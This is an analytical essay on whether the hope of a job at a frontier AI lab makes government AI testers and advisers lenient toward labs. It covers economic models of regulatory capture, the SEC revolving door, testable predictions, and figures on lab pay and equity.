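# The prospect of a frontier lab job as an incentive on serving AI officials

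## The claim and the officials it concerns

Governments now test, buy and regulate advanced AI, and the officials who do that work have skills and knowledge that AI companies also want. These officials can expect that a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) may one day offer them a job. The claim is that this expectation can change what they do while still in office. This effect is the future-job incentive. It can arise without an offer or a bargain, as long as the official wants the job and believes that annoying the company would hurt their chances. Critics fear that it leads to leniency, meaning that the official treats a company more favourably than they would if no job there were in prospect.

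Suppose a government tester finds that a frontier lab's unreleased model gives useful help with a dangerous laboratory procedure in three of twenty attempts. She could spend another week trying to raise that rate, or she could stop there and write that the help is "limited". Both choices are defensible. If the thought of applying to that lab in two years' time sways her towards stopping, the incentive has affected her evaluation. She might not notice its influence herself, and an investigator would find no email or payment.

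The worry is much older than AI. People move back and forth between government and the industries it oversees, a pattern known as the revolving door, and critics have long suspected that the prospect of an industry job makes officials lenient toward that industry.

### Three neighbouring worries

People often run this claim together with three others, partly because a single career can raise all of them.

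Loyalty to a former employer is a separate concern from the hope of a future job. Geoffrey Irving led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he joined the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British body that tests frontier models, in April 2024. In *Why I joined AISI*, he writes that market forces constantly push labs to favour speed over caution, and that he was uneasy doing safety work that also sped up AI. This suggests he isn't inclined to go easy on old colleagues, but it is weak evidence, because he is describing his own motives in a post that ends by inviting applications. Only officials who have worked at a lab can have this kind of loyalty, whereas a career civil servant who never has can still hope to work at one.

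An official may also already hold shares in the company. These pay out if the company does well, whether or not the official ever works there. The official can sell them, but that doesn't remove the hope of a future job that comes with new shares.

The last worry is about contacts. A former official who joins a lab can call old colleagues and knows whose opinion counts, and a lab may hire a well-connected former official simply for those contacts. Any harm from this comes after the official has left government, so even someone who was strict until their last day can cause it.

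Only the future-job incentive is under test here. Evidence for the other three doesn't count as evidence for it.

### What each official can decide

An official can be lenient toward a company only by making decisions that affect it. It therefore matters what each kind of official decides, whether the decision applies to one company or the whole sector, and how much discretion the official has.

| Officials | What they decide about a lab | One company or the sector | Discretion |
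|---|---|---|---|
| Model testers at CAISI and UK AISI | How hard to probe a model and how to describe the result | Tests: one company. Guidance and research: the sector | Wide on technical points, little formal power over release |
| White House advisers | Whether to ask a lab to delay or narrow a release; national policy | Both | Very wide, with few public rules |
| Downing Street advisers | What to recommend to the prime minister on bills, budgets and agreements with labs | Mostly the sector | Wide influence, no formal power |
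| Defence and civilian buyers | Which models the government buys, and on what terms | One company | Moderate, within purchasing rules |
| Export-control officials | Licences, and which products need one | Both | Wide |
| EU AI Office staff | Requests for information, evaluations, groundwork for fines; guidance | Both | Moderate, within the AI Act |
| Legislators' aides | The wording of bills and of questions at hearings | Mostly the sector | Wide in drafting, but the member decides |

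The claim most obviously concerns the officials who test models. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the American counterpart of UK AISI and sits in the Commerce Department. The James Madison Institute, a think tank wary of new AI regulation, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have let it test their models before release since 2024, and that other leading labs have since agreed to do the same. Because this testing is voluntary, a lab that dislikes its treatment can stop sharing models. That gives the testing body a reason to be tactful even if none of its staff ever want to leave, which makes a gentle report harder to interpret. Irving, at UK AISI, describes its purpose as informing governments and helping them coordinate. His work affects every lab at once, since he says he spends most of his time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

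White House advisers have had far more to offer AI companies since the summer of 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary scheme for reviewing advanced models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Within a week, Heath (2026) argued in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the order rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 fits that description. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, recounts that OpenAI limited the model to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request, then got the go-ahead for a broad launch in July. The Center is a liberal think tank and a harsh critic of this administration, but OpenAI itself announced that the government had made the request. An adviser with a say in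 such a decision can give or deny a company weeks of sales.

Formal titles are a poor guide to who has that say. In October Trump named four people to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and others. The body has no statutory authority or budget, according to The Next Web's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026). But its leaders have plenty of power from their other jobs. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission and has opened an investigation there into OpenAI, Anthropic and the research non-profit METR. In London, the prime minister's special advisers can shape a bill or an agreement with a lab, but they cannot exercise statutory powers or authorise public spending themselves, so any favour from them has to pass through a minister or a civil servant.

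Purchasing officers deal with specific companies, and a decision against one lab can benefit a rival. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI signed a contract to supply classified Pentagon systems a day after the government moved against Anthropic over the terms of Anthropic's contract. An individual purchasing officer would have had little say in that dispute, since Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Officers have more discretion in ordinary purchases, mostly in writing the requirements and scoring the bids. Testers are also involved in purchasing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, lists an agreement under which CAISI supports evaluations for federal purchasing.

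Export control is perhaps the strongest power these officials hold. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that it now needs a licence to export something. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic about its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, and the company temporarily withdrew both from all users (Global Government Forum, *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models*, 2026). The legal basis was weak. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, points out that Commerce cited a provision on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, applied it to foreign nationals generally, and did not explain which military uses it meant. Officials who can stretch a rule that far against one company can presumably also choose not to, and a decision to send no letter leaves almost no evidence for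 an outsider to find.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Its staff can ask a lab for documents and evaluate its models, and the Commission can fine a lab up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Staff choose what to pursue and how hard, but their superiors in the Commission make the formal decision on a fine. Staff also help write guidance that applies to every provider.

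Legislators' aides don't make decisions in their own name, but they often draft the text of bills. A bill is usually written for the whole sector, but the threshold in its definitions, such as an amount of computing power or revenue, can determine which labs it covers. An aide who raises that threshold benefits the companies that then fall just below it.

### CAISI in late 2026

CAISI would be the natural place to test the claim, because its staff examine specific models and have the technical skills that labs hire for. But by late 2026 it had become difficult to study, and even its name had changed. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025, and by October 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, after Trump told agencies to stop saying "artificial intelligence".

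The US centre for AI safety has no permanent head. One director lost the job within days of his hiring in April, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The head of NIST has also been serving as acting director. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

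ABC News cited two unnamed former officials who said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, outside their formal employer. In October Reuters, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), had relayed a report of a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House outright, under the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Some observers think the move could bring the centre more prominence and money, while others fear the White House could alter or mute its findings to suit the industry.

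The executive order had already moved some decisions away from CAISI. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, described the new arrangement in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026). The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, and they set the threshold at which a model falls under the scheme. The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. A CAISI tester can therefore do less for a lab than in 2025. If a finding is softened, it is also harder to tell who did it.

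The other problem is publication. In June the administration told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration implemented the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo summarised in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Budd asked the White House to allow the research to be released. The centre has still published some work since then. NIST's listing includes advice on handling incidents and assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, models that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June and August. The Associated Press therefore overstated the case when it reported by November that the centre had stopped publishing its research altogether. On 24 November the centre published draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring how much AI improves a person's ability to do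 a task.

Outsiders can still read how CAISI judges a Chinese developer, which is unlikely ever to employ its staff, but they can see much less of how it judges the American labs that might. This makes the claim especially hard to test, because the useful comparison is between the two.

The wider review scheme is no more transparent. Lawfare's October article *The Many Open Questions* noted that the administration had not published its framework and that outsiders could not be sure which models it covered. The administration later declined to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

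### Who makes the accusation

Suspicion about officials and AI jobs comes from both the American left and right, and both have recently directed it at former Biden administration staff.

In *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), the Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog, accuses former officials of helping AI companies shore up their political power. It counts more than 100 senior Biden staff who went to the industry, which it defines broadly enough to include chip makers, consultancies and investment firms. It says AI companies are hiring people who are likely to hold power again under a future Democratic president. This accusation is mainly about contacts and influence after office. The group doesn't identify a decision that any of these people softened while in government.

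David Sacks, then Trump's AI and crypto adviser, made his accusation from the right on 1 March 2026, in a post that the conservative site MRC Free Speech America reproduces. He was replying to a 2024 clip in which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said Biden officials had planned to confine AI to two or three big companies and shield them from competition. Sacks wrote that this was true and that "those Biden AI staffers" went to work at Anthropic after the administration ended.

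This comes closer to the claim, because Sacks hinted that officials shaped policy in office to suit a later employer, but he named no official and no decision. The evidence for the policy he had in mind is Andreessen's recollection of private meetings, and Andreessen had a stake as an investor in AI start-ups. The post also appeared two days after Trump's order against Anthropic. The policy Andreessen described would have been harsh on start-ups and kind to the largest labs. An official could therefore favour a future employer by being strict with everyone else, which someone looking only for leniency could miss.

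Both accusations also leave out the ordinary turnover of political appointees, who lose their posts when a new president takes over. Many of these officials would have needed a new job in January 2025 no matter how they had treated the labs.

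## Stating the claim so that it can fail

The claim that the prospect of a lab job influences officials can't be tested if it fits every outcome. If a tester goes easy on a lab, critics can say she was hoping to work there, and if she is harsh, they can say she was showing the same lab how good she is. Either explanation could be true of some officials. To test the claim, an investigator has to say in advance which way the prospect of a job should push an official, and what finding would show that it doesn't.

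### The official's choice

Let s be how strict an official is. For someone who tests AI models, it might be the number of days she spends probing one, or how bluntly she words the result. Her choice brings her two things. The first is B(s), the value to her of doing the job well, which includes her conscience, her boss's approval and her chances of promotion. The second is the prospect of a lab job. This is p(s), the chance of an offer if she is that strict, times V, which is how much better the lab job would be than her next best option. Her total payoff is:

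U(s) = B(s) + p(s) × V

An official who could never get a lab job cares only about B(s), which rises as she gets stricter until further strictness becomes wasteful or unfair, and then falls. She chooses s₀, the level of strictness at which B(s) is highest.

Now give her a chance of a lab job. She will adjust her strictness until a small change no longer helps her, which happens when:

B′(s) + p′(s) × V = 0

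The slopes B′(s) and p′(s) measure how much B and p change when she becomes slightly stricter. At s₀ the slope of B is zero, so the slope of p determines which way she moves. If strictness lowers her chance of an offer, she gains by choosing a strictness below s₀, which is leniency. If strictness raises her chance, she chooses a level above s₀. If it has no effect on her chance, she stays at s₀ however much the job is worth.

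Suppose, using invented numbers, that the right amount of testing is ten days, and that the official loses d² units in conscience and reputation if she stops d days early or late. She values the job at 200 units, and each extra day of testing lowers her chance of an offer by one percentage point. Cutting a day then gains her 0.01 × 200 = 2 units on average, while her marginal loss from stopping earlier is 2d. The two are equal at d = 1, so she stops after nine days. If she valued the job twice as much, she would stop after eight. If each extra day raised her chance by one point instead, she would test for eleven.

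An official's incentive to be lenient depends on how much her conduct changes her chance of a job offer, rather than on how high that chance is. An official with only a 5 per cent chance has a reason to be lenient if one harsh report would destroy it, while one who is nearly certain of an offer whatever she does has no such reason. The Revolving Door Project's count of former Biden officials in the industry is therefore weak evidence about leniency, because it measures only how often people move.

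The relevant p is also the official's own estimate. Testers who believe that labs prefer leniency will soften even if labs actually reward toughness. The curve may also rise and then fall, since labs might pass over both very lenient and overzealous officials. The incentive would then pull officials toward the middle.

### Why softness might pay

The two rival hypotheses come from a dispute about why companies hire former officials. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) sets them out for lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. The rent-seeking hypothesis is that employers want people who can influence their old agency, so officials will go easy on industry to win favour. The human-capital hypothesis is that employers want technical skill and knowledge of the rules, so officials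 will work harder and enforce more aggressively.

The economic theory behind the rent-seeking view treats the later job as a payment. Brezis and Weiss (1997) describe a company that cannot safely offer an open bribe, so it offers a job that pays more than the regulator could earn elsewhere. The company will do this if it gains more from lax regulation than the job costs.

The official has to go easy on the company first, and the company could then keep its money. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, show how repetition can solve this problem of trust. In their model, one long-lived company deals with a succession of experts, each of whom works at the agency for a single period. When the company's product is unsafe, the expert finds evidence and can sometimes hide it, though doing so leaves him somewhat worse off. The company later hires him whatever he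 reported, because his expertise is useful, but it pays him extra if he reported no problem. If it ever withholds the extra pay, later experts notice and stop hiding evidence. A company that cares enough about future approvals will therefore keep paying.

The largest extra payment that experts will believe in is:

δq(1 − η)G ÷ (1 − δqη)

Here δ is the weight the company puts on the next period compared with this one, q is the chance that the product is unsafe, η is the chance that the evidence is impossible to hide, and G is what approval is worth to the company. De Chiara and Schwarz illustrate the model with q at 0.5, η at 0.8, G at 20 and the cost of hiding evidence at 0.5. With those values, a company with a δ of 0.9 can credibly promise about 2.8, more than five times the expert's cost of hiding the evidence. A company with a δ below about 0.23 cannot promise enough to sway the expert.

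A secret bribe would fail in this setting because the next expert could not see whether the company had paid it. A hire is public, and the company can always tell a court that it wanted the person's skills. Nobody has to make an explicit deal, as long as each expert can see how the company treated the last one.

The company in this theory hires every expert, so p is flat and the pay slopes instead. The simple formula above treats V as fixed and should be corrected to use the slope of the product pV. A lab could make an offer to every tester who leaves government and still reward the lenient ones with a more senior role or more shares. A study that recorded only who got hired would miss this.

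Some of the theory's conditions fit AI testing quite well. Labs release new models often and expect to deal with the same agencies for years. In the theory, the expert's report is public, whereas the US government now publishes little about its tests of American models. But colleagues in a small agency would probably know who had been lenient and where that person went next, so secrecy may hide the pattern from outsiders without weakening it much.

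### Why strictness might pay

The best-known argument for the opposite slope is in Che (1995), *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*. The expertise that makes an official attractive to industry can also make her better at regulating it, so the hope of a job gives her a reason to learn. She may also regulate more aggressively to show a company what she can do. Che adds that an official who hopes to sell her silence may investigate harder, because she needs to find something to be silent about. If the deal then falls through, the public benefits from what she found.

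All this depends on why employers hire former officials. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Revolving Doors and Corruption* (2014) explains that the benefits in Che's account disappear if companies hire former regulators only for their influence over the agency. The same post describes two critics who both wanted longer waiting periods before officials could take certain private work, but disagreed about how the prospect of that work would affect enforcement. One feared that officials would enforce the law too timidly, to please future employers. The other, Mike Koehler, feared that they would enforce it too aggressively, because aggressive enforcement creates demand for the defence and compliance advice they would later sell.

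Salant (1995), *Behind the Revolving Door*, is often cited alongside Che, but it is about investment by regulated utilities. A utility that builds an expensive plant has to trust that regulators won't take advantage of it once the money is spent. Salant shows that when managers and regulators serve limited terms that begin and end together, the incentive to invest is minimal. Staggered terms and a revolving door can strengthen that incentive, as long as each side responds to what the other did before. So a friendlier regulator can sometimes leave the public better off. A lab that voluntarily shares unreleased models also needs some trust in the testers, but this bears on whether leniency does harm, not on whether it occurs.

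The legal scholar David Zaring goes further than either economist. In *Against Being Against the Revolving Door* (2013), he argues that most officials have plenty of reasons to do a good job, and that doing it well may raise what they can earn later. He also looked at the careers of elite federal prosecutors in Manhattan and found no evidence that those who left had done favours for the people they regulated. This is some evidence, but it is limited because career histories show where a prosecutor worked next, not which charges she decided not to bring.

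The view Zaring rejects is also narrower than the claim about AI officials. According to Compliance Week, he describes that view as "essentially a bribe, paid through the prospect of lucrative future employment". Someone can reject it and still think that officials avoid annoying people they may want to work for. The same problem weakens an argument from Robert Khuzami, a former head of enforcement at the SEC. He wrote that anyone who undermined an investigation for the sake of a job would be so dishonest that no employer would want them. That may well be true of sabotage, but it applies much less to a tester who writes "limited" where "moderate" would also have been defensible, since no future employer would see that as a betrayal.

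### Leniency without a bargain

Several processes could make officials go easy without a bargain.

The simplest case is the wish to avoid giving offence. Miller and Curry (2026), in *From Prosecutor to Partner*, quote the journalist Jesse Eisinger's remark that many prosecutors "want their adversaries to imagine them as future partners". They suggest that a reputation for being reasonable may serve such a prosecutor better than one for aggression, and they report that federal prosecutors who later left for private practice were more lenient toward corporate defendants. The formula fully covers this case, because the official believes that p falls as she gets stricter and acts on that belief.

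Self-censorship is harder to classify. A tester may never propose an awkward experiment, or may leave a worrying result out of a draft before anyone else reads it. If she does so with a future employer in mind, the formula applies, although an investigator who reads only finished reports will find no sign of it. But she may also hold back because her bosses want good relations with the lab. In that case, the pressure acts through B, the value of doing her current job as her bosses see it, rather than through p.

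Officials can also gradually come to see things as the industry does, which ProMarket calls cultural capture. One possible example is that SEC lawyers often join firms that defend companies but almost never join firms that sue companies on behalf of shareholders, even though one leading shareholder firm earns about as much per lawyer. None of the enforcement lawyers whom the study identified as working at the SEC in 2015 left to do traditional shareholder litigation. ProMarket suggests that these lawyers deal constantly with defence lawyers and absorb their low opinion of such suits. Another possible explanation is that shareholder firms have less use for an SEC background.

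The formula misses this kind of change because it treats B as fixed. An official who has absorbed a lab's outlook honestly believes that the milder report is better, so s₀ has moved. Whether that counts as an effect of the future job depends on what caused it. If the cause was contact with lab staff, the job played no part, and a colleague who would never leave government would change just as much. But people also adopt the attitudes of a group they hope to join, which sociologists call anticipatory socialisation. In that case the job is the underlying cause, though barring the official from taking it next month would probably not restore her earlier view.

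### Crypto lawyers at the SEC

The SEC lawyers who worked on cryptocurrency seem at first to be evidence for both slopes. In the early 2020s the agency sued several large crypto companies, including Coinbase and Ripple, and private law firms then hired some of the people who had worked on the cases. Ladan Stewart, who worked on the Coinbase case, left in early 2024 for White & Case, where a senior partner called her experience "a significant asset", according to Axios' *SEC's revolving door has crypto lawyers switching sides*. David Hirsch, who had run the SEC's crypto unit, went to McGuireWoods. The firm praised his grasp of how regulators think, according to Blockworks' *Crypto hiring*.

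These hires show that a record of suing crypto companies did not make a lawyer unemployable, but not that it helped. To learn how a harsher record affects job prospects, one would need to know how equally able lawyers with milder records fared, and nobody seems to have made that comparison. The firms' publicity is slightly more informative, since they chose to advertise the enforcement work, but White & Case was mostly advertising Stewart's rank. *Former SEC crypto lawyer bumps into the revolving door* (Schwartz, 2024) reported that the firm presented her as head of the SEC's crypto litigation unit, while a former colleague described her job as middle management. An ambitious lawyer could conclude from this that working on famous cases helps a career, which is different from concluding that being harsh in them does.

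Some in the industry then publicly criticised the enforcers. In December 2024, a month after Donald Trump's election, Coinbase's chief executive Brian Armstrong wrote that his company would drop any law firm that hired people who had "committed these bad deeds". He singled out Milbank for hiring Gurbir Grewal, the SEC's former director of enforcement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Threatens Law Firms Over Government Hires* (2024). Ripple's chief legal officer also criticised the departing lawyers on social media.

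Some law firms may have listened. Securities Docket's *Vendetta" Against SEC Staff in Crypto Enforcement* (2025) quotes a Politico report in which an anonymous former SEC employee said that one law firm had declined to interview someone at the agency because of the firm's crypto work, and that another had withdrawn an offer. Coinbase's chief legal officer, Paul Grewal, replied that people are free to seek work wherever they like and that his company is free to choose whom it works with, according to The Daily Hodl's *SEC Officials Say Crypto Industry Targeting Agency in ‘Italian Vendetta’* (2025).

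Armstrong's post states a negative slope about as plainly as any company is likely to. The evidence that law firms acted on it is thin, consisting of two incidents reported by one unnamed person. But a threat can work even if companies seldom carry it out, because officials act on what they expect. The post came too late to soften the cases that provoked it. If it changed anyone's conduct, it would have been that of lawyers still at the SEC, and perhaps not in the way Armstrong wanted. Jenkins (2024), in *Crypto*, mocked the idea that a vendetta would improve relations with regulators and suggested that the industry should worry more about the lawyers who were staying.

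The slope also seems to have shifted with politics. While the SEC was suing crypto companies, those companies needed people who knew how the agency worked. Axios quotes the columnist Matt Levine's line that "Strict regulation makes the revolving door spin faster." But when the SEC as a whole is strict, all of its lawyers become more valuable to the defence side, including one who quietly went easy on a company. The agency's strictness can therefore raise p for everyone there, even if a lawyer lowers her own p by being strict.

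### What changes when the employer is a lab

In the crypto cases, the employers were law firms, and Coinbase could only pressure them. A lab can itself hire the officials who test its models, so any grudge or gratitude toward them directly affects the hiring decision.

The slope could still have either sign. Labs have their own reasons to find dangerous flaws before release, and a government tester who discovers something their staff missed has given them good evidence that she is worth hiring. But s covers both rigour, meaning how hard she looks, and severity, meaning how she describes what she found and what she recommends, and these may affect her job prospects in opposite ways. A lab could admire an extra week of probing but resent a blunt summary that delays its launch. An official who wanted to work there would then test thoroughly but soften her summary. Miller and Curry allow for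 a similar split among prosecutors, who may pursue individual executives aggressively while going easy on the company. A study that measured only hours of testing would find that the job prospect had made officials stricter, while one that measured only the severity of their summaries might find the opposite.

Because labs compete, a harsh report on one can also improve an official's job prospects at another. Suppose a harsh report on lab A lowers her chance of a job there by six percentage points and raises her chances at B and C, which benefit from A's delay, by one point each. If she values the three jobs equally, the net effect is minus four points, which gives her a reason to soften the report. But if she only wants to work at B, the report helps her. She might then be harsh on A and soft on B, and an investigator who averaged her decisions could find no leniency. Her harshness toward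 A would also look like the zeal that the human-capital hypothesis predicts.

Most officials probably don't know which lab will hire them, or whether any will, so the safe course is to be lenient with all of them. Comparing how an official treats different labs would then not reveal the leniency, because she treats them all the same. An investigator would have to compare her with officials who have no prospect of a lab job, or compare how she treats American and Chinese developers.

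The prospect of a lab job should give officials less incentive to go easy on the whole industry than to favour one lab. De Chiara and Schwarz consider a single company that receives all the benefit when an expert goes easy. With several labs, one that paid extra to an official who had been lenient to the whole industry would bear the full cost but share the benefit with its rivals. Labs should therefore be keener to reward favours to themselves. Officials could still go easy on everyone out of caution, even if no lab rewarded them for it.

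The slope may also differ between officials. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) summarises a study of 6,430 directors and executives at large American companies, of whom 495 had come from government, and argues that the effects of the revolving door vary. The flow varied a lot by agency, and the later jobs varied too. The study tracked careers, not conduct in office, so it can't show the sign of the slope for any of these groups. A commenter on the Global Anticorruption Blog post guesses, plausibly, that employers judge junior prosecutors on the quality of their casework but want senior officials for their contacts. If AI follows the same pattern, p could rise with strictness for a technical tester at CAISI and fall with it for a White House adviser, and the two effects might cancel out in pooled data.

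### Predictions

The testable claim is that, among officials with similar skills and duties, a better prospect of a lab job leads to more lenient treatment of labs. An investigator should decide which officials to study and how to measure strictness before looking at the results. The last column of the table lists findings that would count against the claim if the study was large enough to detect a difference.

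| Comparison | Rent-seeking hypothesis | Human-capital hypothesis | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials who later join a lab, and similar colleagues who don't | Those who join were softer in office | Those who join were more thorough and stricter | No difference, or those who join were stricter |
| An official's later employer, and its rivals | Softer on the later employer, perhaps harsher on rivals | At least as strict on the later employer | Equal treatment, though this leaves sector-wide leniency possible |
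| American labs, and developers that would never hire the official | Milder wording for American labs when the test results are the same | Equal rigour and equally plain wording | The same wording for the same results |
| Before and after lab jobs become more valuable | Officials soften | Officials work harder and become stricter | No change, or stricter conduct |
| Officials who are free to join a lab, and officials whom a rule prevents from joining | Those who are free are softer | Those who are free are stricter | No difference, which would suggest that any softness comes from superiors or a shared outlook |
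| How hard officials test, and how they word the results | Mild wording, even after thorough testing | Thorough testing and blunt wording | Wording that doesn't vary with job prospects |
| Equally skilled officials with mild and strict records | Mild officials get more or better offers | Strict officials get more or better offers | Strictness makes no difference to offers, and officials know this |

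## What a future lab job is worth, and how likely it is

To estimate the incentive on a particular official, an investigator needs to know how much better a lab job would be than her next best option (V) and how much leniency would raise her chance of getting it. Pay data give a rough idea of V. There is much less evidence on the chance of an offer, and nobody has measured how leniency changes it.

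### Pay in office and pay at a lab

Most white-collar federal employees are on a pay scale called the General Schedule, which is capped at $197,200 in 2026. Managers above that scale, in the Senior Executive Service, can earn up to $228,000 at most large agencies. UK AISI gives its technical staff an allowance on top of an ordinary civil service salary. Its 2025 job advertisements offered total pay of about £65,000 for junior researchers and up to £145,000 for the most senior.

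The best recent figure for lab pay comes from Anthropic, which had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public. Its compensation costs averaged $106,920 per employee per month in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.28 million a year (Kabir 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). That is six and a half times the General Schedule ceiling.

A former official would probably earn less than that. The average includes executives and star researchers, who usually earn more than a policy hire would. It also measures the cost to the company, which normally records share awards at their value on the day it grants them, so the figure may differ a lot from what employees eventually receive.

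The advertisement for a specific job is a better starting point. California requires most employers to state a salary range, though not the value of any shares, so an investigator has to estimate the equity separately. This matters even more for OpenAI, which is still private and has no comparable prospectus.

If an official is going to leave government anyway, V is the difference between the lab job and the other outside jobs she could get, not between the lab job and her government job. A machine-learning engineer at CAISI could probably get a well-paid job at an ordinary software company, and a White House adviser could become a lobbyist or consultant. Comparing a $1.28 million package with a federal salary would therefore greatly exaggerate what an official who is leaving anyway stands to lose by annoying a lab.

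### How an equity package works

An equity package usually starts with a grant of either restricted stock units or options. Restricted stock units are promises to hand over shares later at no charge. Options are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, and they are worth exercising only if the shares are worth more than that price.

The share price at the time of the grant determines how much the employee can gain. Suppose a lab offers a former official stock units worth $2 million when its shares cost $83. She gets about 24,100 shares. That number is fixed, so if the price doubles, her package is worth $4 million.

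She then has to earn the shares by staying, which is called vesting and often takes four years. On an even schedule she would receive about 6,000 shares a year, and she would lose the rest if she left.

While the company is private, she usually can't sell vested shares until it arranges a sale in which it or outside investors buy shares from staff. An initial public offering (IPO) lists the shares on a stock exchange, but existing holders usually have to accept a lock-up, a period after the listing in which they can't sell freely. Anthropic's lock-up is fairly short. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reported that employees and other insiders, apart from the founders, could sell up to 10 per cent of their locked-up holdings from the first trading day. More shares could become available 27, 48, 62 and 76 days after the prospectus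 date, subject to further conditions.

That lock-up probably wouldn't affect an official who joined Anthropic in 2027, since it should end before her first shares vest. Once they vest, she could sell them at the market price almost immediately, subject to the usual restrictions on insider trading. A listed company's shares are therefore easier to sell than a private company's, even if they have less room to grow.

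Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over*, put the combined wealth of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at $232 billion at the IPO price, or roughly $44 million each. But according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026), this total includes about 1.03 billion stock units that employees had not yet worked long enough to earn. At $83 a share, those units make up more than a third of the total. The calculation also ignores taxes and the roughly $5.2 billion that employees would have to pay to exercise their options.

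An average also doesn't show how unevenly a company distributes its shares. At least 400 early hires were set to be worth $100 million or more, according to a CNBC report that Fore cites. An official considering a job in 2027 should not expect anything close to that, because the early hires joined when the shares were far cheaper.

### The listings and the reward for joining early

Anthropic has been a public company since 19 November 2026. It sent regulators a confidential draft of its registration papers on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026) and filed them publicly on 26 October. It priced its shares at $83, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion. The offering raised $81.3 billion, more than any IPO before it, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026).

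The price has moved a lot since then. The shares opened at $111.50 (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026) and ended the first day at $97.17 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*, 2026). They fell as low as $73.85 the following week and then closed at $106.45 on 30 November (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026). For the hypothetical official above, one year's shares would have risen in value from about $445,000 to $641,000 within days. A risk-averse person would value such a package at less than its headline price.

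OpenAI has not listed its shares. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was an "ill-advised moment to go public" and pushed the offering to 2027 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). By 1 December the company was aiming for the first half of 2027. It was also trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026). In September it had wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors were less interested than it expected.

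When a company's valuation is rising, people who join early get more shares for the same pay. Anthropic's outstanding options have an average exercise price of $2.91. An option on $1 million worth of shares at that price covers about 344,000 shares, and would yield a gain of about $27.5 million at a share price of $83. An option on $1 million worth of shares granted at $83 would cover only about 12,000 shares and yield nothing until the price rose further.

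The prospect of a lab job can affect when an official leaves as well as how she behaves. If she expects a lab's shares to rise by 30 per cent over the next year, she will expect a grant of fixed dollar value to contain about 23 per cent fewer shares by the end of it. She may therefore leave in the middle of a project, which hurts her agency even if she never did the lab a favour. An official who plans to leave soon also has more reason to stay on good terms with the lab now, although she has less time to be lenient.

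The timing also makes departures harder to interpret. If a group of officials leaves for a lab shortly before it goes public, they may simply be responding to the share price. Their departure is evidence that they valued the job, but it doesn't show that they did anything in office to earn it.

Anthropic can no longer offer the most extreme version of this incentive. Shares bought at $83 would match the gain already made on shares bought at $2.91 only if the company were worth about $43 trillion, which is more than the US economy produces in a year. OpenAI could still offer a gain when it lists, but its reduced target shows that a late private valuation can also be too high. Officials could reasonably hope for large pay packages at either company, but not for fortunes like those of the first few hundred employees.

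### The chance of an offer

The Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) breaks down the group's count of more than 100 people by employer, with 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic, 9 at Meta and 3 at Palantir.

These numbers show that such moves happen regularly, but not how likely any official is to make one. Estimating that would also require the number of officials who could have moved. The group built its list by searching for former officials who now work at AI companies or sit on their boards, so it leaves out those who went elsewhere.

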